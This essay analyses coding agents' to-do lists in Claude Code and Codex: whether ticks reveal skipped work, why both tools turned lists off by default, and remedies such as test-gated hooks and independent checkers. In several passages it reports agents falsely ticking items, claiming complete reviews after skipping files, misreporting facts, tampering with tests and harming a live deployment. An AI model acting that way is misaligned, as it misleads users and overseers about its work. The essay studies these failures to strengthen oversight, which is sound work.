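Participants judged 77% of the answers correctly with the list and 73% without it. The reported percentages and averages imply that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers in each condition. The small gain came from participants wrongly rejecting two fewer correct answers when they had the list.

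The list raised participants' average confidence in the wrong answers they accepted from 3.64 to 4.82 on a seven-point scale. They were also faster when they caught an error, taking about 230 seconds with the list and 271 without it.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that the green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence, but the design can't isolate their effect because the version with the list also had highlighted evidence, links and a list of the agent's assumptions. The study had only 12 participants, so the true effect on accuracy could be considerably larger or smaller than the measured one.

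An earlier study by the same team gives some support for leaving unmet items visibly unticked. Twelve people tried three ways of summarizing an agent's work. They caught 65% of wrong answers with a checklist of requirements that left unmet ones unticked, 52% with a written summary that linked to evidence, and 39% with a flowchart of the steps. One participant preferred the checklist because it showed what the agent could not find. But each display came with different questions, so the errors in the checklist condition may have been easier to catch.

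The flowchart result suggests that users may trust a list of what the agent did even when the work is wrong or incomplete. Participants who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process seemed reasonable. The to-do list in the rate-limiting example also describes a reasonable process, and it would look just as reasonable if the agent had skipped half the work.

In a small case of skipped work from the team's first study, a participant asked the agent to add garlic puffs and fries to a pizza order. The agent's log listed three items in the basket, and the participant believed it, but the basket held only two. The participant could have noticed that an item was missing by looking at the basket in the browser window beside the log.

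### Watching live and reading at the end

A user who watches the list live can see an item disappear or several items get ticked off at once, and can interrupt the agent, while a user who reads the list at the end sees only the last version. Developers seem to spend much more effort on reading the list at the end than on watching it live.

For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at Microsoft, in July and August 2025. The developers rarely monitored agents in real time. Most never deliberately looked at an agent's reasoning while it worked, and the few who looked at logs usually just glanced at them. The researchers think this may be because the developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly. The form of oversight the developers discussed most was checking the result afterwards.

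Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, observed 19 developers working with their usual agents and asked them to diagram how they supervised the agents. The developers distinguished monitoring, when they followed the agent's work, from waiting, when they turned to something else, and separated both from the review at the end. Some planned another task while waiting, and one sometimes watched YouTube. Another alternated between monitoring and waiting: "Sometimes I read them and sometimes I don't."

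The researchers also examined a sample of 30 Reddit threads, in which they marked 366 passages about reviewing finished work, 73 about monitoring and 74 about waiting. The counts reflect what developers chose to write about, not how they divided their time, but they are consistent with the interviews.

Dissanayake and colleagues heard similar accounts when they interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI before their experiment. One user gave an agent a prompt, did something else and came back only to inspect what it had built. Another scrolled through YouTube while Codex worked. Several knew they were checking less and thought this was reasonable for unimportant tasks. Others noticed this only afterwards, for instance when an AI cited an article that didn't exist.

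Users who are present can miss problems too. In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025), 14 of 31 users ran into at least one operational error. Many users of OpenAI's web-browsing agent Operator didn't notice its errors, because it generally froze without showing a message. An arrow that stays beside a blocked to-do item could be just as easy to overlook.

Disclosure is especially important at the end of a job. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes the browser agent in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' studies, notes that it is harder to verify whether an agent reached its goal when the user isn't watching closely or is running several tasks. Some designers now build for users who return after being away. *Project Progress Desk* (2026) presents a program that compares reports from Claude Code and Codex with a checklist for each project, and shows progress, obstacles and pending decisions in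 one view.

A user who reads only the final list can't see that the agent deleted an item earlier. Some of the developers in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study could miss such a deletion, because when they reviewed finished work, they relied heavily on the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. They also judged the quality of the work partly by the quality of the plan.

### Correcting a misunderstanding early

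The strongest argument for a visible list is that the user can correct a misunderstood request before the agent has done much work based on it. Experiments in which users could approve or edit plans in advance give this some support, but many users left the plan unchanged.

Kumar and colleagues' spreadsheet agent asked clarifying questions, proposed a plan of up to seven steps and waited for approval. It then marked each step as pending, in progress or done while it worked. Twenty-four people used this agent for one task, such as making a household budget, and used a version that didn't show a plan for a second task.

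With the plan, users stated only 14% of their requirements after the agent had started editing the spreadsheet, compared with 41% without it. Most of this benefit probably came from the questions that accompanied the plan, which a to-do list in Claude Code or Codex doesn't include. Users gave 37% of their new requirements in answer to a question and only 7% after reading the plan.

Ten of the 24 users changed the first plan. Fourteen said they liked being able to edit or rearrange the steps, but only two edited them directly. The finished spreadsheets were similar with and without the plan. Users preferred the version with the plan on most measures, although it took longer (10.4 minutes versus 8.8) and they felt it required more attention. A visible plan may therefore make people feel more in control without changing the result much.

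*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) describes a much larger experiment with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5, now an old model. Everyone saw the agent's plans for six everyday tasks, including setting alarms and booking flights. About half could edit the plans. Separately, about half could correct the agent's actions as it worked.

One task closely resembles the rate-limiting example. The user wanted two currency transactions, and the agent's plan put both in a single step. The agent could perform only one action per step, so it skipped one transaction. A tutorial had explained this limit to the participants.

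None of the users who couldn't edit the plan got this task right, even if they could correct the agent's actions later. In the two groups that could edit it, 10% and 13% succeeded. So a visible plan let some users get the agent to do work it would otherwise have skipped, but roughly nine in ten of those who could edit the plan failed to do so.

Part of the problem was that participants trusted flawed plans. Three of the six tasks had a flawed plan, and 79% to 97% of participants who couldn't edit trusted these plans to produce a correct result, depending on the task and group. Being able to edit didn't make people significantly better at telling good plans from bad ones. Some participants wrote that the plans looked good and left no room for improvement.

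Editing also increased mental demand, time pressure and frustration, and made participants less confident in the plans. Some users damaged correct plans. In the alarm task, the groups that couldn't edit the plan succeeded 95% and 89% of the time, compared with 75% and 82% for the groups that could. Reading a short to-do list should be much less work than editing a detailed plan, so these problems may be smaller in Claude Code or Codex.

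Developers' own accounts are more favourable. The developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed drafted plans with their agents to avoid repairs later, and one said it was better to settle the design first than to change the code afterwards. Correcting an agent partway through was less reliable. One developer found that an agent didn't get back on track after a correction and had to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again. If that is common, a misunderstanding takes far less work to fix when the user spots it in the first minute than after an hour.

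The first version of a to-do list is well suited to helping users notice skipped work. It appears near the start of the job, when the user probably still has the request in mind and may not have turned to something else. No items are ticked yet, so a false tick can't mislead the user.

Users can still correct a misunderstanding early only if the plan's wording reveals it, and "add rate limiting" doesn't. A developer in Park and colleagues' study said that a plan "cannot capture all of my intent" and that the agent fills some of the gaps by guessing, which becomes visible only at the final review. For the reset endpoint, the reviewer would have to send repeated password-reset requests at that stage to see whether the service ever refuses one.

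## Why did Claude Code and Codex switch their lists off by default?

Anthropic says it switched the list off in Claude Code because its newer models keep track of multi-step work without a written list. Vaughan, a developer who writes about Codex, attributes the change there to conflicts with other planning tools and to runs that nobody watches, though this may not be OpenAI's own explanation. These reasons mostly concern how the list helps the model, and they don't show whether users need it to notice skipped work.

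### What changed, and when

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic removed TodoWrite and the Task tools from Claude Code on Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and newer models, according to its changelog (Anthropic, 2026). The change came in version 2.1.233 (*github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.233*).

On 10 September Anthropic reversed the rule so that it now lists the models that keep the tools: the Claude 3 models, Opus 4.0 to 4.7, Sonnet 4.0 to 4.6, and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic's documentation dates the current defaults to version 2.1.268, which is almost certainly the 10 September release because the documentation lists the same models.

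Both rules give the same result for Claude models under their usual names. They differ for models that Claude Code doesn't recognize, which probably kept the tools in August but now get them only if the user asks. This affects other companies' models, which some people run in Claude Code. It may also affect older Claude models, such as Sonnet 4.6, because a company that uses Claude through a cloud provider can rename the model, and Claude Code may not recognize the new name.

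Most subscribers now probably work without a list. On 22 September Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which isn't among the models that keep the list tools, and made Opus the default on the plans that still defaulted to Sonnet.

OpenAI changed the default for every model in Codex at once. *Codex CLI v0.152.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that OpenAI merged the change on 31 August and shipped it the next day. Under the new default, Codex no longer gives the model the `update_plan` tool, and it drops its planning instructions from six places, including the main prompt, the subagent instructions and the compaction prompt.

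The decision reversed one OpenAI had made less than a year earlier, in October 2025, when it removed the settings for turning the tool off. Vaughan cites a later GitHub issue titled "Allow disabling the built-in update_plan tool independently". OpenAI may have settled on the new default quite late, since the title of a code change it merged on 30 August still describes the tool as "default-enabled".

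Neither company seems to have reversed its decision since. The September rule is still in Anthropic's documentation, and the Codex release notes from 29 October to 18 November, reproduced in Releasebot's *Codex Updates & Release Notes* (2026), list no change to `update_plan`.

### Turning the list back on

In Claude Code, the user sets an environment variable, a setting that the program reads when it starts:

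```
CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TODO_TOOLS=1 claude
```

This brings back the Task tools. A user who prefers TodoWrite can also set `CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TASKS=0`. Developers building their own applications on Claude Code can instead name one of the list tools in the `allowedTools` option. The similar `tools` option limits the agent to the built-in tools specified there, so a developer who specifies only the list tools would leave the agent unable to edit files.

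In Codex, the user adds two lines to the configuration file `config.toml`, either for all projects or for one:

```toml
[tools.update_plan]
enabled = true
```

Some users may not realize that they need to do this. Vaughan warns that Codex may stop writing plan updates without showing an error. Codex also doesn't change a project's own instructions, so an AGENTS.md file might still tell the agent to update the plan before marking a step complete, even though the agent has no tool for doing so.

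### The reasons given

Anthropic gives no reason for the change in its changelog, but writes in its developer documentation that newer models "track multi-step work without a written todo list". It gives no figures there to support the claim, which goes further than Thariq's argument in January that Claude no longer needed TodoWrite for smaller tasks.

Anthropic advises developers to turn the tools back on only if their application reads the tool calls, either to log the agent's activity or to display progress. It treats showing the list to users as a choice for application developers, and doesn't discuss what a person at the terminal might lose without it.

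Vaughan's first reason for the Codex change is that when teams connected a task tracker such as Linear or Jira to Codex, the model had two tools for recording the same progress. It sometimes updated the Codex plan, sometimes the tracker, and sometimes both, so the two could show different statuses for the same step. This is a problem for disclosure too, because a user who sees "run the test suite" ticked in one place and open in the other doesn't know which to believe. His second reason is that plan updates in automated runs use tokens although nobody reads them.

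Both are good reasons to let people turn the tool off, but weaker reasons to have it off by default, because neither applies to someone who watches Codex work and has no other planner. Vaughan himself advises such users to turn it on. OpenAI could have kept the list in interactive sessions and dropped it from automated ones, which is how Codex worked for about a month in 2025. OpenAI may have had other reasons, for example that newer models no longer benefit from a plan, but that is a guess.

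### An experiment with and without a plan

*An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a plan helps the agent itself by running four models in a custom harness, with and without a planning tool, and keeping everything else the same.

The researchers' tool is also called `update_plan`, and its status rules closely resemble Anthropic's and OpenAI's. For any task of about three steps or more, the model had to write a plan before doing anything else, and the harness showed it the current plan before every turn. In the runs without a plan, they removed the tool, the instructions and the reminders.

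Three of the models were versions of Nvidia's Nemotron-3 with 30, 120 and 550 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers whose count is a rough measure of a model's size. The fourth was Mistral Medium 3.5, with 128 billion. The agents worked on SWE-Bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from software projects on GitHub, and Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 command-line tasks.

Each cell below gives the result without a plan, then with one.

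| Model | SWE-Bench: tasks solved | SWE-Bench: cost per task | Terminal-Bench: tasks solved | Terminal-Bench: cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 13.6% → 25.2% | $0.02 → $0.09 | 9.0% → 13.5% | $0.08 → $0.14 |
| Nemotron-3 120B | 46.6% → 44.0% | $0.25 → $0.34 | 28.1% → 28.1% | $0.38 → $0.28 |
| Nemotron-3 550B | 67.8% → 65.8% | $3.31 → $2.33 | 46.1% → 44.9% | $2.52 → $2.43 |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 69.0% → 68.6% | $4.65 → $3.14 | 39.3% → 37.1% | $3.71 → $2.22 |

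The plan nearly doubled the weakest model's success rate on SWE-Bench, and this was the only statistically significant difference in success among the eight comparisons. Without a plan, that model tended to stop early. Its median run lasted 5 turns, and 68.6% of its runs ended before it had changed any file. With a plan, the median rose to 40 turns, and the share of runs that ended without a file change fell to 27.8%.

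For the two strongest models, the plan mainly saved money. On SWE-Bench it cut their costs by about 30% and 32%. Their success rates were 2.0 and 0.4 percentage points lower, or ten and two tasks out of 500, which could easily be chance. The median run fell from 108 turns to 74 for the large Nemotron model and from 68 to 53 for Mistral.

The 120-billion-parameter model falls in between, and its results show that a plan doesn't always keep an agent going. It ended 24.4% of its SWE-Bench runs without an edit when it had a plan, compared with 15.6% when it had none.

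These results partly fit Anthropic's claim, since the stronger models solved about as many tasks without a written plan. The results don't suggest that removing the plan saves money. But none of the four models came from Anthropic or OpenAI, and Fan and colleagues caution that the point at which a plan stops helping may differ for other models.

Under Anthropic's September rule, a user who runs a small model from another company in Claude Code gets no list by default. Judging by the weakest model's result, a model like that may have the most to gain from one. Anthropic's explanation covers only newer models, so it doesn't justify this part of the change.

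### Cheaper because the agent checks less

The stronger models saved money on SWE-Bench mostly by checking less after editing the code. Fan and colleagues used a language model to label each turn by the agent's work, such as finding the fault, fixing it or verifying the fix. Most of the turns that disappeared were verification.

The researchers call this verification redundant, which is reasonable for a benchmark. The success rate hardly moved, and the benchmark's own tests decide whether the code works. The harness also ran a quick automatic check for basic mistakes after most edits to Python files, whether or not there was a plan.

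A user, by contrast, often has no separate set of tests and relies partly on what the agent checked. Suppose two agents write the same correct rate limit. One tests it five times before ticking "add rate limiting", and the other ticks it after a single test. The second agent has less evidence for its tick, and over many jobs an agent that works this way will probably tick more items wrongly.

The plan may even have prompted the agents to stop, because once a model has ticked every step, the list has no steps left to prompt more checking. Fan and colleagues conclude that planning affects when an agent stops, but they didn't test whether the ticks were the cause or whether they were accurate. Their records could be used to start testing both, since they show when each agent updated its plan and what it had checked by then.

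The experiment has two other weaknesses as evidence about to-do lists. A SWE-Bench task usually asks the agent to resolve a single issue, so the agent has few separate requests to track. A plan might help a strong model more when a user asks for several things, such as limits on two endpoints, tests, a full test run and new documentation. The agents without a plan also had some reminder of unfinished work, because the harness's summaries of the older part of a long run included a heading for pending work.

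### One cost measurement from Claude Code

Classmethod, a company that resells Anthropic's products, reported the opposite effect on cost. When it ran the same task without the list tools, the number of turns fell from 7 to 5, the output from 2,286 tokens to 1,373, and the cost from $0.405 to $0.323. It attributed the saving to avoiding the ten tool calls that the agent had made to create and update list items.

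The saving was $0.082, or 20% of the original $0.405. Classmethod reports about 25% because it divides by the new cost instead. Classmethod doesn't describe the task or say how many times it ran the task, so some of the difference in cost may be chance.

Both results can be right, because maintaining a list takes work but can also make other work unnecessary. A seven-turn job has little other work to cut, so the list adds more than it saves. In a 108-turn job, a plan that removes 34 turns saves much more work than it takes to maintain.

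The number of calls also depends on the tool. The Task tools need one call to create each item, one to start it and one to complete it, so the four-item list in the rate-limiting example takes twelve calls. A tool that sends the whole plan, like the one in the experiment, needs only five: one to write the plan with its first step in progress, and one as each step finishes.

A list's effect on cost also depends on token prices. The harness resends the conversation to the model at every turn, so fewer turns means paying for less repeated text. Fan and colleagues list a single input price for each model, with no discount for repeated text, but Anthropic discounts it heavily. With Opus 5.5, for example, it charges $4 per million tokens of new input but only $0.20 per million for text the model has recently processed. Avoiding a turn therefore saves less in Claude Code, and the tokens the model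 writes to maintain the list make up more of the bill.

The newer Claude models may also check their work fewer times than the models in the experiment did, so a list would save less. Someone would have to run the same long jobs in Claude Code with and without the tools to find out.

### What the reasons leave out

The experiment and the cost measurement cover success, turns, tokens and money. These measures show whether the list helps the agent do the job, but not whether it helps the user see which parts of the request are unfinished.

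The best defence of the change is that a model that keeps track of its work well will skip less of it and so have less to disclose, which is probably true to some extent. But in tests by Smyth and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, whose lists are now off by default, were among the models that usually claimed a complete review after skipping files.

Vaughan's point about unwatched runs concerns the reader of the list only in that these runs have none. He comes closest to considering the user when he explains what users lose when the tool is off. He describes the plan panel as a live view of progress that complements the conversation, and he recommends the tool for interactive work partly for that reason.

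### What the user sees without a list

Suppose the user from the rate-limiting example makes the same request with a newer Claude model and default settings. According to Classmethod, Claude now explains its plan in prose and then starts working. It might write that it will add rate limiting, test it, run the full test suite and update the documentation.

The user has lost very little at that point. Like the list, the sentence fails to name the two endpoints, and the user has the same chance to notice this and object.

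The difference appears once the agent starts working, when the sentence scrolls up the screen and nothing marks which parts are finished. When the missing database stops the test run, no open item stays in view to remind the user to ask about it. The user then depends on the final report, which may leave this out.

Removing the list also removes its false ticks, including the one beside "add rate limiting". But the user may then trust the final report instead.

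Vaughan writes that the plan panel in Codex disappears when the tool is off, but also that a plan the user approved in advance stays as it was and never marks its steps as completed. If the second description is right for some sessions, the plan could mislead users in a new way, because finished steps would look as if the agent hadn't started them.

When the user sets a long-running goal, Codex still marks the whole job as pending, active, paused or complete. A single status is much less informative than one for each task, since it can't show that the agent finished the documentation but not the test run.

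Switching the lists off also leaves less information in the session record. Anthropic notes that the list calls no longer appear in the stream of messages an application receives. A program that searches those calls for deleted items will find nothing, and a progress display built from them will stay empty. A user with a hook that checks each completed task would also need to turn the tools back on, because the hook presumably never runs without them.

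Claude Code still has a `/tasks` command, which may confuse people who are looking for the list. It shows background work, such as subagents and commands that are still running, not the parts of the user's request.

### Other ways to follow the work

Claude Code has gained some displays that partly make up for the loss, although Anthropic doesn't present them as replacements. On 3 September, about three weeks after the first removal, it added a panel that shows uncommitted changes to the code while Claude edits. The panel is better evidence than a tick because it shows the changes themselves. In the example, the user could see that the agent had added nothing to the password-reset code.

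But they would have to notice what is missing, which is hard for anyone who doesn't know the code. The panel also can't show that the test run never finished, because a failed command may leave no trace in the files.

Another view, `/focus`, shows only the user's prompt, a one-line summary of the work and the response. The original request is then close to the final report, which makes it easier to notice that the reset endpoint is missing from the report. The view also hides the failed test command, so the user relies more on the agent to report honestly.

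The most relevant addition is "You should know", an optional feature that Anthropic released on 1 October. A second agent follows the session and flags things that the user or Claude might miss. Unlike a to-do list, this agent could in principle point out a requirement that the first agent never wrote down. However, it can also misread the request the same way the first agent did, and Anthropic gives no results for the feature in the changelog.

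### How people reacted

There is little evidence of how ordinary users reacted to the change. The GitHub issue shows that at least one person wanted the option to turn off the Codex plan, but it predates the new default.

Both commentators treated the change mainly as something to check before upgrading. Classmethod listed it as a breaking change and warned that anyone who follows long tasks through the list would see progress presented differently, but expected a straightforward update for everyone else. Vaughan called the Codex change the largest in its release and the least prominent in the release notes, and advised teams to test any workflow that depends on plan updates. Neither discussed whether users would find it harder to notice skipped work.

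Figures on how many users turned the lists back on would help, but they would probably understate how many people want them. Many users may not know the setting exists, and those who started with a newer model may never have seen a list.

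## What would make a checkmark trustworthy?

A checkmark is more trustworthy when the agent can't add it on its word alone. Test results, programs that reject completions and second models all help prevent false checkmarks, though they require very different amounts of resources. Catching requirements that never became items also takes a list that starts from the user's request and that the agent can't quietly shorten.

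### A log beside the tick

The simplest remedy is to have the agent write down what it did. In OpenDev, an open-source coding agent for the terminal, the model ticks off items with a tool called `complete_todo` and can attach a message recording what it accomplished (Bui, 2026, *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*).

A message describing the work can help when an item is broad, even if nothing verifies it. For "add rate limiting", an agent might write "limited login to five attempts a minute", which gives the user a fair chance of noticing that the reset endpoint was left out. But the message is optional, and an agent that wrongly believes the test run succeeded will write that in the message too.

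The log becomes evidence when the harness fills it in from the result of a command. *Loop Engineering* proposes a record with six fields. For the login limit, it might look like this:

```
claim      login refuses a sixth attempt within a minute
artifact   the login code
version    the exact state of the files tested
verifier   the login tests, run by the harness
result     pass
timestamp  14:32
```

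An item may close only if each claim it requires has a record marked "pass" that matches the current version of the work. If the agent edits the login code after the test, the old record no longer counts and the test has to run again. An ordinary tick isn't tied to a version, so it stays when a later change breaks the feature.

The harness should also show the result itself, because an agent can misreport good evidence. In *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion*, Gao (2026) tested how agents interpret such evidence. All 122 verdicts the agents delivered were correct, but 16 responses misreported the facts and another 11 exceeded their authorized scope.

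### How much a passing test adds

A test result is only as reliable as the test, and the agent usually chooses the test. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (Luo, Wei and colleagues, 2026) measured how good those choices are. The researchers ran ten agents on Terminal-Bench 2.1, found when each agent first had a complete solution, and rebuilt that state to see whether the benchmark's own tests accepted it. They then compared the benchmark's results with those of the agent's own checks.

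The agents checked their work in 99.53% of cases. Their checks exposed 61.43% of the wrong solutions and passed 90.25% of the correct ones. When a check reported an error, the solution was wrong 92.65% of the time. When the checks found nothing, the solution was correct only 51.52% of the time.

The difficulty of the tasks partly explains that last figure. The averages imply that only about 31% of first solutions were correct, so a clean result did raise the odds that a solution was correct. But a correct solution was only about 2.3 times as likely to pass as a wrong one, barely better than the ratio of about two for a tick in the earlier calculation with *f* = 0.5.

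So attaching the output of a test the agent chose mostly helps when the test fails. The log would contain the database error, which would show that the tick beside "run the test suite" is misleading. But the output would not show whether the reset endpoint works, since the agent wrote tests only for login and they pass. A test that the user or a colleague wrote in advance is much better evidence.

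### A hook that refuses the tick

Claude Code users can already require a test to pass before an agent can mark a task completed. According to Anthropic's *Hooks reference*, the `TaskCompleted` event occurs when an agent marks a task completed with `TaskUpdate`. Claude Code then runs the user's script and passes it the task's ID, subject and any description. If the script exits with code 2, the task stays open and the model receives the script's error message.

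A minimal script for a JavaScript project looks like this:

```bash
#!/bin/bash
subject=$(jq -r '.task_subject')
if ! npm test; then
  echo "The suite failed, so this item stays open: $subject" >&2
  exit 2
fi
```

In the rate-limiting example, the agent can no longer tick "run the test suite", because the suite fails without a database. It can't tick "update docs" either, however good the documentation is, because the hook runs for every task and this script doesn't check which task it is. The user sees four open items and can't tell which one has the problem.

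The script could read the subject and run the suite only for items about code. The check would then depend on the agent's wording, and a filter that looks for the word "test" might miss an item called "make sure everything works". If the script instead ran the whole suite for every tick, checking six items with a ten-minute suite would take an hour.

If a database is available, the suite passes and the hook accepts "add rate limiting", even though no test covers the reset endpoint. The user has to choose whether the hook accepts or rejects such items by default. *Bounded Loops* (2026), which examines how checks of this kind fail, recommends rejecting whatever the check can't measure. Many systems accept it instead. On GitHub, for example, a required check that reports "skipped" counts as satisfied, which *Agentic process evidence* (2026) warns about.

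Refusing by default works for the reset endpoint, where someone can write a test, but the documentation item would never close. A crude check could confirm that the documentation file has changed and mentions password resets, but that risks what *Bounded Loops* calls hollowing, in which a document keeps its structure and loses its content while the check tests only structure. The project recorded 14 instances. For the documentation, a separate status such as "done, not checked" would be more accurate than either default, though Claude Code doesn't have one.

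A hook also has to inspect something the agent can't simply declare. *IACDM* (2026), a method for building software with AI, first made each stage depend on yes-or-no boxes that the agent filled in. The paper concludes that this enforced bookkeeping instead of work, so the rule for tests was changed to require a separate process to observe them passing. The paper also admits that an agent with access to the files could still edit the stored record.

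In the training runs that *The Verification Horizon* analyses, agents tampered with the tests' expected results in 3.69% of attempts and with the software that runs the tests in 8.25%. These attempts succeeded less often than average, so tampering wasn't a reliable way to pass. A user who relies on a hook should still keep its script and the most important tests where the agent can't change them.

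### A second model as checker

When no test exists, another model can check the work. `TaskCompleted` accepts two kinds of hook for this. A prompt hook sends the event's data to a Claude model, which returns a decision. That model receives the item's wording but can't open files, so it has little evidence for deciding whether "add rate limiting" was done. An agent hook starts a checker that has tools and could read the password-reset code or send the endpoint a burst of requests.

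*Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) has the best comparison of such designs. It tests 17 of them with seven coding models on selected tasks from Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Verified. In some designs, when the agent tried to finish, the harness reopened the work and told the same agent to check it again. In others, a separate, cheaper model reviewed the work, ran its own tests and sent its findings back to the agent.

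| Design | Gain on Terminal-Bench | Gain on SWE-bench | Cost compared with no extra checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness rejects completion, same agent rechecks | 2.1 to 6.0 points | 4.1 to 6.2 points | 1.48 to 1.76 times |
| Separate model reviews the work | 5.9 to 9.5 points | 3.9 to 6.6 points | 1.00 to 1.25 times |

The separate reviewer did at least as well in its best version and cost much less. For example, an agent had to write a search pattern for log lines containing an address and a date. It tested the pattern and declared the job complete. The reviewer then tried a line with the date before the address, which the pattern missed, and the agent fixed the fault.

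Rechecking by the same agent sometimes did harm. One agent, told to recheck a working deployment, published test content to the live branches and left it there, which turned a pass into a fail.

These gains are in tasks solved, so they measure the accuracy of ticks only indirectly. Without extra checking, the models failed about 45% of the Terminal-Bench tasks and 29% of the SWE-bench tasks, and the best reviewer prevented between a fifth and a quarter of those failures. It may also have found failures that the agent didn't fix. In one run, the reviewer confirmed that a cleanup step was incomplete, but the agent ran out of time to repair it. That finding is still useful to a user who wants to know about skipped work, provided the harness shows it and leaves the item open.

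What the checker sees also matters, because a checker that reads the agent's explanation may accept the agent's mistake along with it. In *StateAct* (2026), which describes an agent that operates a computer, the final checker receives only the user's exact instruction and access to the machine. It never sees the plan or the agent's reasons for stopping, and it rejects evidence that exists only in a side file the agent made. A checker like this could notice that the reset endpoint was skipped even if the to-do list never mentioned it, because the endpoint is in the user's instruction. *Verify-Gated Completion as Admission Control in a Governed Multi-Agent Runtime* (2026) sensibly bars the checker from repairing the work, because it would then be approving its own changes.

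Checking less often can keep the cost down. In *SWE-VERIFIER*, Zou, Chennareddy and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to score a coding agent's next action and ask for alternatives only when the score was low. With one agent, the small model intervened at only 3.43% of steps, and the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks solved rose from 75.47% to 77.20% at 1.09 times the cost. With another agent, the share rose from 72.60% to 74.27% at 1.13 times the cost. The gains are close to the variation between runs, and the costs exclude running the small model.

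A pilot experiment by the same team is more relevant to checkmarks. When the agent compared alternatives at every step, it solved 76.0% of tasks at 2.32 times the normal cost. When it compared them only at closeout steps, as it was wrapping up, it solved 76.6% at 1.29 times the normal cost. An agent is also wrapping up when it ticks off an item, so that would be a natural place for a check, though Zou and colleagues didn't test this.

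Checkers also make mistakes, and many of those mistakes are lenient. An engineer at Anthropic who built a separate evaluator for long coding jobs saw early versions find real problems, then justify approving the work anyway. They also tested superficially. After several rounds of adjustment, the evaluator caught the kind of omission a checkmark hides. In a music program, for example, it found that the record button switched on and off but captured no sound.

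In one comparison, the full system, which also included a planner, cost more than 20 times as much as a single agent, though it attempted a much larger product. With a newer model, the engineer cut the evaluator back to a pass at the end and found it worthwhile only for work at the edge of what the model could do alone. Rate limiting on two endpoints is well within what current models can do alone, so a cheap reviewer makes more sense there.

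A checker also can't be sure that the tests fit the request. *The Verification Horizon* describes a model used to assess this fit in training tasks. Depending on the setup, human annotators agreed with 73% to 79% of its positive results, and it found 77% to 87% of the cases they had marked positive.

### A list the agent can't shorten

None of these checks works on an item that is missing from the list. Anthropic has described a harness for very long jobs that addresses this problem. According to *Seven Mental · 心智七篇*, a set of notes on agent design, one agent first writes a list of more than 200 features into a file. The agents that do the work may change only the field in each entry that records whether the feature passes. Each entry also has its own test steps, as ZenML's *LLMOps database* explains, and the instructions call it "unacceptable to remove or edit tests".

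Claude Code users can enforce some rules with hooks, which is stronger than giving the model an instruction. A `PreToolUse` hook runs before a tool call and can block it, so a script could reject any `TaskUpdate` call that sets an item to "deleted". A `TaskCreated` hook could reject items that have no description. Both need the list tools, which newer models don't get by default.

Plans change for good reasons, so blocking every deletion would go too far. A better list would keep a dropped item visible and mark it as blocked or skipped, with a reason, similar to OpenAI's plan closure rule.

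An agent that thinks the documentation update is unnecessary would then leave a line such as "update docs: skipped, addresses unchanged", and the user could overrule it. Fixed IDs similarly make rewording visible. If item 5 changes from "run the test suite" to "run the login tests", the harness can show both versions.

The list also has to start from the request rather than from the agent's idea of the work. For example, each item could quote the words of the request that it covers. "Login and password-reset endpoints" would then produce two items, and any phrase without an item would be easy to spot. OpenDev does something similar one step later, by turning the steps of a user-approved plan into to-do items. But if the plan leaves out the reset endpoint, the list will too.

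This remedy raises *c*, the share of skipped requirements that have an item, while hooks and checkers lower *f*, the chance of a false tick. The two effects multiply, so each helps more when combined with the other. The table starts from the earlier illustration, in which the list reveals 12% of skipped work, and still assumes that the user notices 60% of open items.

| Change | *c* | *f* | Skipped work revealed |
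|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4 | 0.5 | 12% |
| Hooks and checkers only | 0.4 | 0.05 | 23% |
| Protected list only | 0.9 | 0.5 | 27% |
| Both | 0.9 | 0.05 | 51% |

The values are invented, and there seems to be no controlled test of how much a protected list helps. The main drawback of such a list is its length. At Anthropic, the evaluator and the coding agent agreed in advance on what "done" meant for each stage of work, and one stage had 27 criteria. Few users will read a list that long while the agent works.

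### An account of every item at the end

The agent can give the same information in its final report, without a live list, by giving each part of the request a status with evidence or a reason. This mainly helps when the agent would otherwise not mention skipped work, which was common in Smyth and colleagues' file reviews. An agent that must write a line about every file has to either claim to have read it or admit that it didn't.

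The agent can still write a false line in its account, so the account needs the same evidence as a checkmark. In Claude Code, a `Stop` hook runs when the agent finishes responding, whether or not the list tools are on. It receives the text of the final message and can send the agent back to work with an explanation. A simple script could check that the account gives a status for every part of the request. An agent hook could also compare the account with the code.

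The harness shouldn't keep sending an agent back to unfinished items indefinitely, because an agent that can't stop until every item is ticked has a reason to tick something falsely. Claude Code ends the turn after hooks have sent the agent back eight times in a row, although the count restarts whenever the agent calls a tool. OpenDev reminds its agent about unfinished items at most twice and then lets it stop. For disclosure, letting the agent stop is right as long as the unfinished items stay visibly open.

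People skim long reports, so a 40-line account could bury the one line that matters. This is hardly a problem for a small job, since six lines fit within Codex's default limit of ten. For a large job, the report can list unfinished items first and reduce the rest to a count, such as "37 of 40 done". The harness should do the counting, because an agent that decides which items to mention can leave one out. If the harness reports 37 of 40 done and the agent lists only two unfinished items, readers can tell that one is missing.

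When a report puts the exceptions first, readers may take a report with no exceptions as proof that nothing is missing, much as many of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants did with a passing check. A count of items that nobody checked, such as "40 done, 12 not checked", would help a little.

### The rate-limiting job again

Suppose the user makes the original request with all these measures in place. The harness builds six items from the request, one for each limit, one for each set of tests, one for the full test run and one for the documentation. As before, the agent adds the login limit, forgets the reset endpoint and has no database.

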